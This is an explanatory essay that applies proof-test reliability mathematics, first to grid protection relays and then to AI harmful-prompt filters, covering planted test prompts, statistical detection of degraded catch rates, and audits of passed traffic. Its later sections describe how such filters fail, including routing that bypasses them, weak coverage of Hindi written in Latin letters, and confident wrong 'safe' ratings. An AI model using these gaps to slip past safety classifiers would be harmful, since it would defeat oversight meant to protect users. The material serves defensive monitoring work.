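Suppose relays of a certain type fail silently at a rate of 0.02 a year, and technicians test each one every six years. A relay then has about a 12% chance of failing between two tests. The failure may come early or late in the interval, so a relay that fails stays dead for three years on average before a test reveals it. The relay is therefore unavailable for about half of 12%, or 6%, of the time. In general:

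average unavailability = λT / 2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous failures that only a test or a real emergency reveals, and T is the time between tests.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive the formula from the chance that a device is dead at time *t* after its last test, which is 1 − e^(−λt). When λt is small, this chance is close to λt, so it rises almost linearly from zero just after a test to λT just before the next, averaging λT/2. The exact calculation for the example gives 5.8%. A company with 1,000 such relays that spreads its tests evenly over the years would have about 58 dead relays on any given day and wouldn't know which ones. Lundteigen and Rausand call this unknown unavailability. When a relay is out for repair, its unavailability is known, and operators can take precautions.

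A clean test record for one device is weak evidence of its failure rate, λ. In one of their examples, a component fails at a rate of two per million hours, or 0.0175 a year. With yearly tests, it passes an average of about 56 before failing one. Even a site with 25 such components would find a failure only about once every two years, so companies need records from many devices to estimate the rate.

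Manufacturers' figures are a poor substitute for failure rates observed in use. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF warns in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (2010) that predicted rates are often at least ten times lower than observed ones, partly because manufacturers leave out failures they blame on how customers operate the equipment. If the true rate is 0.02 but the company believes it is 0.002, it will calculate an unavailability of 0.6% instead of 6%.

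Duplicate relays help less than one might expect from the 6% figure. Suppose either of two relays can trip a line, they fail independently, and technicians test both on the same day. By Lundteigen and Rausand's formula, (λT)² / 3, neither relay works 0.48% of the time. This is more than 6% of 6%, or 0.36%, because both relays are most likely to have failed late in the test interval. Testing them three years apart would lower the figure to 0.30% at no extra cost. Failures with a shared cause matter more than test timing. If 10% of failures disable both relays at once, the line has no working relay about 1% of the time, and shared failures account for more than half of that.

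### Failures that a test leaves behind

The formula assumes that each test finds every failure and that repairs are quick. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, calculates the effect of a test that finds only some failures. An emergency valve fails at a rate of 0.016 a year, and the plant shuts down for a full test every four years, so the valve is unavailable 3.2% of the time. Staff can also move the valve partway every three months while the plant runs. This partial test reveals failures that occur at a rate of 0.009 a year, such as a stuck valve, but not the other 0.007, such as a valve that doesn't close completely.

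The partial tests reduce the unavailability to 1.5%. Running them every hour would reduce it only to 1.4%, because the failures they miss can go undetected for up to four years, until the next full test. The failure rates are invented for illustration, but the same limit applies to any safeguard with a part that nobody tests.

Even the full test misses some failures, which SINTEF calls test independent failures. For example, technicians may test a gas detector by feeding gas in through a special port, which doesn't reveal that dirt has blocked the openings where gas from a real leak would enter. A valve may close in every test but lack the force to close against the pressure in a real emergency.

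SINTEF adds the probability of such failures to the formula as a constant. If 3% of relays have a setting that would make them miss a real fault, the total in the first example rises from 6% to about 9%. Testing every year instead of every six years would cut the total to 4%, but no test schedule could bring it below 3%.

Testing can also disable a safeguard, for instance when technicians leave a detector in override mode. If one test in 100 leaves a relay disabled until the next test, this adds one percentage point to the relay's unavailability, however often it is tested. Switching from yearly to monthly tests would then reduce unavailability only from 2% to about 1.1%, for 12 times the work.

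The HSE guidance applies the formula only to safeguards that face a real demand at most once a year. As a rule of thumb, the expected number of demands between tests should be far below one, so that testing usually reveals a failure before the safeguard is needed. If a line has a fault every 20 years on average and technicians test its relay every six years, the expected number is 0.3, so a failed relay will sometimes go unnoticed until a fault occurs.

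### How North American grid companies test relays

NERC's *Reliability Standard PRC-005-6* sets the longest time that companies may leave between tests. It allows more time for equipment that monitors itself.

| Equipment | Longest interval |
|---|---|
| Relay without self-monitoring | 6 years |
| Digital relay that tests itself and sends an alarm if it fails | 12 years |
| Coil that opens the circuit breaker | 6 years |
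| Rest of the trip circuit, if unmonitored | 12 years |
| Communication channel, if unmonitored | 4 months for a basic check, 6 years for a full one |
| Path that carries the alarms, if unmonitored | 12 years |

These are calendar years that start on the 1 January after a test, so a relay tested in January can wait almost seven years.

Doubling the interval for a self-monitoring relay is reasonable if the monitoring catches at least half of the failures. With a total failure rate of 0.02 a year, catching half leaves 0.01 undetected, and the unavailability is again 0.01 × 12 / 2, or 6%. Catching 90% would lower it to 1.2%. Monitoring helps only if the alarm reaches someone, so the standard requires it to arrive within 24 hours at a place where staff can start a repair. The alarm path can also fail silently, so it has its own row in the table.

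The standard requires technicians to check that a relay's settings are "as specified". This check catches settings loaded into the wrong relay but not a setting that an engineer chose badly, so the zone 3 setting on the Sammis-Star line would have passed.

Under a second standard, NERC's *PRC-004-6*, real disturbances in effect serve as tests. After a protection system opens a breaker, the owner has 120 days to find out whether its equipment misoperated. Once the owner identifies a cause, it has 60 days to write a plan to correct the problem and assess whether its other protection systems need the same correction. It can instead explain why a correction is beyond its control or would not make the grid more reliable.

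These reviews draw on far more realistic conditions than a bench test, but they begin only after a breaker has opened or staff have stepped in because the protection did not act. They therefore miss a failed relay on a line that has had no faults. SINTEF's more basic objection is that finding a failure during a real emergency is too late. ReliabilityFirst adds that companies often restore power quickly without a thorough diagnosis, so the same protection misoperates again.

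### What the misoperation figures show

The misoperation rate across North America fell from 6.4% of operations in 2020 to 5.6% in 2024, by NERC's counts. In the western grid, it was 4.55% in 2024 (WECC, *2024 Misoperations Report*, 2025) and 4.3% in the last quarter of 2025. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* reports a rate of nearly 6% for the Midwest in 2024 and projects a similar one for 2025.

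The 5.6% is the ratio of wrong operations to all operations, and most of the wrong operations are needless trips. It isn't comparable to the 6% in the worked example, which is the share of time that a relay is dead. In the western grid in late 2025, failures to trip and slow trips during a fault came to only about one for every 200 operations.

Misoperations were still involved in 34 of the 60 serious transmission-related events that companies reported to NERC in 2024 under its event-analysis criteria, and in 46 of the 70 reported in 2023.

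Across North America, the most common causes of misoperations are incorrect settings and relays that fail or malfunction, but the balance varies by region. In the western grid, incorrect settings caused 41% of misoperations in 2024 and relay failures caused 14%. In ReliabilityFirst's region, relay failures were the most common cause between 2020 and 2024. Equipment problems accounted for 44% of misoperations there, human errors such as wrong settings and faulty designs for 39%, and unknown or other causes for 17%. ReliabilityFirst is particularly concerned about misoperations with unknown causes, because the defect is still there and may cause another one.

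More frequent proof tests would mainly help find failed equipment. To find a wrong setting, someone has to recalculate what the relay should do, using an up-to-date model of the grid. According to a July 2026 presentation, NERC (2026) was preparing a detailed analysis of the 2025 misoperations, beginning with incorrect settings and relay failures.

### Four faults in 23 seconds

NERC's *Multiple Faults in Rapid Succession Contribute to Relay Misoperations* (2021) describes a disturbance that exposed several defects at once. A tropical storm had sprayed salt water over a substation beside a tidal channel, and the rain stopped before washing the salt off. When light rain wetted the salt later that week, four insulators flashed over within 23 seconds. The protection cleared each fault quickly and correctly, but other relays tripped healthy lines, and some consumers lost power. The company restored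 power to all of them within 33 minutes.

The first fault exposed a welded contact in a scheme that checks whether a breaker has opened after a trip command and disconnects the neighboring equipment if it hasn't. Because the contact had welded shut, the scheme registered an open breaker as closed and tripped a healthy line. A proof test could have found the weld only if it had formed before the test. The chance that the weld was present when the insulators flashed over depended on the failure rate and the test interval, as in the formula.

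The same fault also triggered a backup function on a phase angle regulator, a transformer that controls how much power flows along a line. The function needed a voltage measurement to determine a fault's direction, but the device that would supply it had not been installed yet. Engineers assumed that the relay would disable the function without this measurement, but the function stayed active and responded to faults in any direction. Checking that the settings matched the specification would not have corrected this misunderstanding. NERC recommends peer review and simulated faults before such equipment enters service. The regulator already had two sets of differential relays and did not need the backup function.

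During the second fault, a small transformer that feeds current measurements to a relay gave a false reading, and the relay tripped another line. The transformer should have worked up to 400 volts but reached its limit at 42. Nobody had noticed the problem, so it presumably measured ordinary load correctly. PRC-005 requires companies to verify that such devices supply current and voltage signals to the relays, and a transformer with this defect could probably pass that check on a normal day. A test at the level of a real fault found the defect after the event, and would have found it earlier.

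Two more lines tripped because distance relays several miles away reached too far. Engineers had set zone 1 to cover 80% of each line's length, but the relays responded to faults at the far end. The lines were underground cables in steel pipes, and strong fault currents magnetize the steel, which changes the impedance that the relays measure. The engineers had allowed for this effect, but not for several faults in a row, with other lines tripping in between and changing the path of the current. NERC describes this combination as beyond the design basis.

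A bench test based on the engineers' own studies would not have found the zone 1 problem, because it would have used the same wrong impedance. The company has since set zone 1 on these cables to switch on only when the main protection loses its communication channel.

### Planted test prompts

A filter's weights don't wear out like a relay's contacts. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*, a chapter on software in safety systems, explains that the average probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508 is mainly meant for hardware. It models software as a series of independent trials, each with the same chance of failure. For a filter, that chance is the share of harmful prompts it misses, which stays fixed only if the software and the traffic don't change.

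The system around the filter can still break at any moment, for instance when a software change routes prompts around the filter. The time between tests therefore matters, as it does for a relay, but harmful prompts are much more common than short circuits. Suppose 100 harmful prompts arrive each day and a working filter catches 75 of them. If the company tests the filter once a week, a break lasts three and a half days on average and lets through about 260 extra harmful prompts. With hourly tests, a break lets through one or two extra on average.

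A company can test a live filter by planting prompts it knows to be harmful and checking that the filter flags them. The planted prompts have to take the same route as users' prompts, through both the app and the API if the company offers both. Sending them straight to the filter, like using the gas detector's special port, shows that the filter works but not that users' prompts reach it. The company also has to keep the planted prompts out of the filter's training data, or the filter may learn to recognize them and keep flagging them after it has become worse at flagging other harmful prompts.

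A few planted prompts are enough to reveal that the filter is not running. If a working filter catches 75% of them, the chance that it misses five in a row is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%.

A partial loss is harder to detect. Suppose the catch rate falls from 75% to 50%, and the company plants ten prompts and raises an alarm if the filter catches five or fewer. The company will detect the fall only 62% of the time, and a filter that still catches 75% will set off the alarm in 8% of tests. With 100 planted prompts and an alarm at 62 or fewer catches, the company will detect the fall more than 99% of the time, with false alarms in less than 1% of tests.

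Comparing scores can reveal a change with fewer prompts than checking only whether the filter flags them. A classifier whose weights and settings have not changed should give the same text practically the same score every time. If a planted prompt that used to score 0.93 now scores 0.81, something has changed, even though the filter still flags it. This works less well when the filter is a language model whose answers vary from one run to the next.

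### Repeating the test after every change

Planted prompts run continuously, so the set has to be small. After a change to the system, the company can run a larger set of labeled prompts, both harmful and harmless, before users are affected. If the main model was updated, the results may show that the threshold needs resetting. Changes that seem unrelated to safety also call for this test. In Leong's experiment, lowering the cap on the length of a model's replies to save money stopped it from returning any scores.

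A company therefore needs to know when something has changed. Under PRC-005, companies don't have to routinely recheck the settings of a relay that, among other self-checks, raises an alarm whenever its settings change. An AI company could similarly start the labeled test automatically whenever anyone changes the model, the filter, the threshold, the instructions or the routing.

Using the same prompts before and after a change makes the test more sensitive. Suppose a filter catches 225 of 300 harmful prompts before a change and 207 afterwards, a fall from 75% to 69%. If the two tests used different prompts, the difference could easily be chance. If they used the same prompts, the company can compare the verdicts on each one, and might find that 20 went from caught to missed and only two from missed to caught. A split that uneven would almost never happen by chance.

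### What 300 perfect results prove

A filter that catches all 300 harmful prompts in a test could still have a true miss rate above zero. If the rate were 1%, the chance of no misses would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A higher rate would make a perfect result even less likely, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%.

With no misses in *n* tests, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3 / *n*, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a miss. A single miss in 300 tests raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

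The tests have to be independent. If someone wrote ten harmful prompts and had a language model reword each one 30 times, the filter may catch all 30 versions of a prompt or miss them all. In the worst case, the 300 results carry no more information than ten, and catching every prompt shows only that the miss rate is below 26%.

### Reading what the filter let through

A labeled test shows how the filter handles prompts the company already has. To find what it misses in live traffic, people have to read some of the prompts it passed.

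The more rarely a filter passes a harmful prompt, the more passed prompts reviewers need to read to find one. If one in 10,000 passed prompts is harmful, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* is 0.9999 to the power of *n*. This chance falls to 5% at about 30,000 prompts, so reviewers have to read that many for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful prompt. At a minute each, this takes 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work for one person.

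Audits are more practical when misses are common. In Zhang and Ren's tests at IBM, the self-harm detector let through 19,894 log entries, of which 57, or one in 349, concerned self-harm. A modest audit of about 1,050 of those entries, chosen at random, would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one miss.

Finding one missed prompt is much easier than measuring the miss rate. In the first section's example, a filter flags 75 harmful prompts and misses 25, which are among the 9,826 prompts it passes. Suppose reviewers read 1,200 of the passed prompts and find three harmful ones. Scaling up gives an estimate of 25 misses and a catch rate of 75%, both correct. But another sample of the same size could easily have contained one harmful prompt or five. The 95% range runs from about five misses to 72, so the catch rate could be between 51% and 94%.

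Reviewers make mistakes too. If they overlook one harmful prompt in five, the sample has to grow from 30,000 to 37,500. If they wrongly label one harmless prompt in 1,000 as harmful, they will flag about 30 harmless prompts in the sample of 30,000 and only three harmful ones, so a second person has to check every flagged prompt.

The sample also has to come from everything that reached the model, not just from the filter's log. A prompt that bypassed the filter does not appear in that log, so an audit of the log alone would miss the filter's most complete failures.

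### Random or targeted audits?

Reviewers can find missed prompts faster by reading the ones most likely to be harmful, such as those that scored just below the threshold or that a second model flagged.

For example, suppose a filter passes a million prompts, of which 100 are harmful, and 60 of those 100 are among the 10,000 prompts with the highest scores. About one in 167 prompts in this high-scoring group is harmful, so reading about 500 of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful prompt. A random audit of all million prompts would require reading about 30,000 for the same chance.

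The other 40 harmful prompts are spread among the 990,000 that the filter rated safe, so an audit of high scores would never find them. They may be the more important ones, because they show what the filter doesn't detect at all. In Sandoval and Topcu's tests, Llama Guard assigned high confidence to many of its incorrect "safe" ratings.

A targeted audit also can't measure the overall miss rate by itself. Its rate of one harmful prompt in 167 is far higher than the true overall rate of one in 10,000. To correct for this, the company can sample both groups and scale each result to the size of its group. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 prompts from each and find six harmful ones in the high-scoring group and none in the rest. The estimate for the high-scoring group is 60 harmful prompts. For the rest, finding none in 1,000 is consistent with a rate of up to 0.3%, or almost 3,000 harmful prompts.

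The company would be wrong to report that its filter missed about 60 prompts. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the group where reviewers found nothing, and only more random sampling can reduce it. A sensible plan is to use targeted audits to find mistakes to correct and random audits to estimate how many remain.

### Tests drawn from the design conditions

The limit of 3 / *n* applies only to prompts like those in the test. Sabadin and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard-8B missed 8.6% of harmful statements in English and 77.1% in Hindi written in Latin letters. A company that tested it only in English would measure a miss rate of about 8.6%. If a tenth of the harmful statements it received were in Hindi written this way and the rest were in English, the true rate would be about 15%. Testing 30,000 English statements instead of 300 would give a more precise rate for English but would not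 reveal the higher rate for Hindi.

The HSE valve has the same problem, since more frequent partial tests don't detect failures in the parts they leave out. HSE groups most of these untested failures as "other unknown failures". A company can find some of the gaps in its tests beforehand, for example by counting how many of its users write in Hindi, but it can't do this for a kind of harm that nobody has thought of. Similarly, grid engineers could have simulated four faults in 23 seconds at the substation by the channel, but they had no particular reason to choose that combination before it happened.

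Random audits can partly fill this gap because they use prompts from real users rather than the company's guesses about what users might send. When reviewers find a new kind of missed prompt, they can add examples to the labeled set and search earlier traffic for others, much as PRC-004 requires grid companies to check their other relays after a misoperation. But audits will still miss harm that the reviewers don't recognize.
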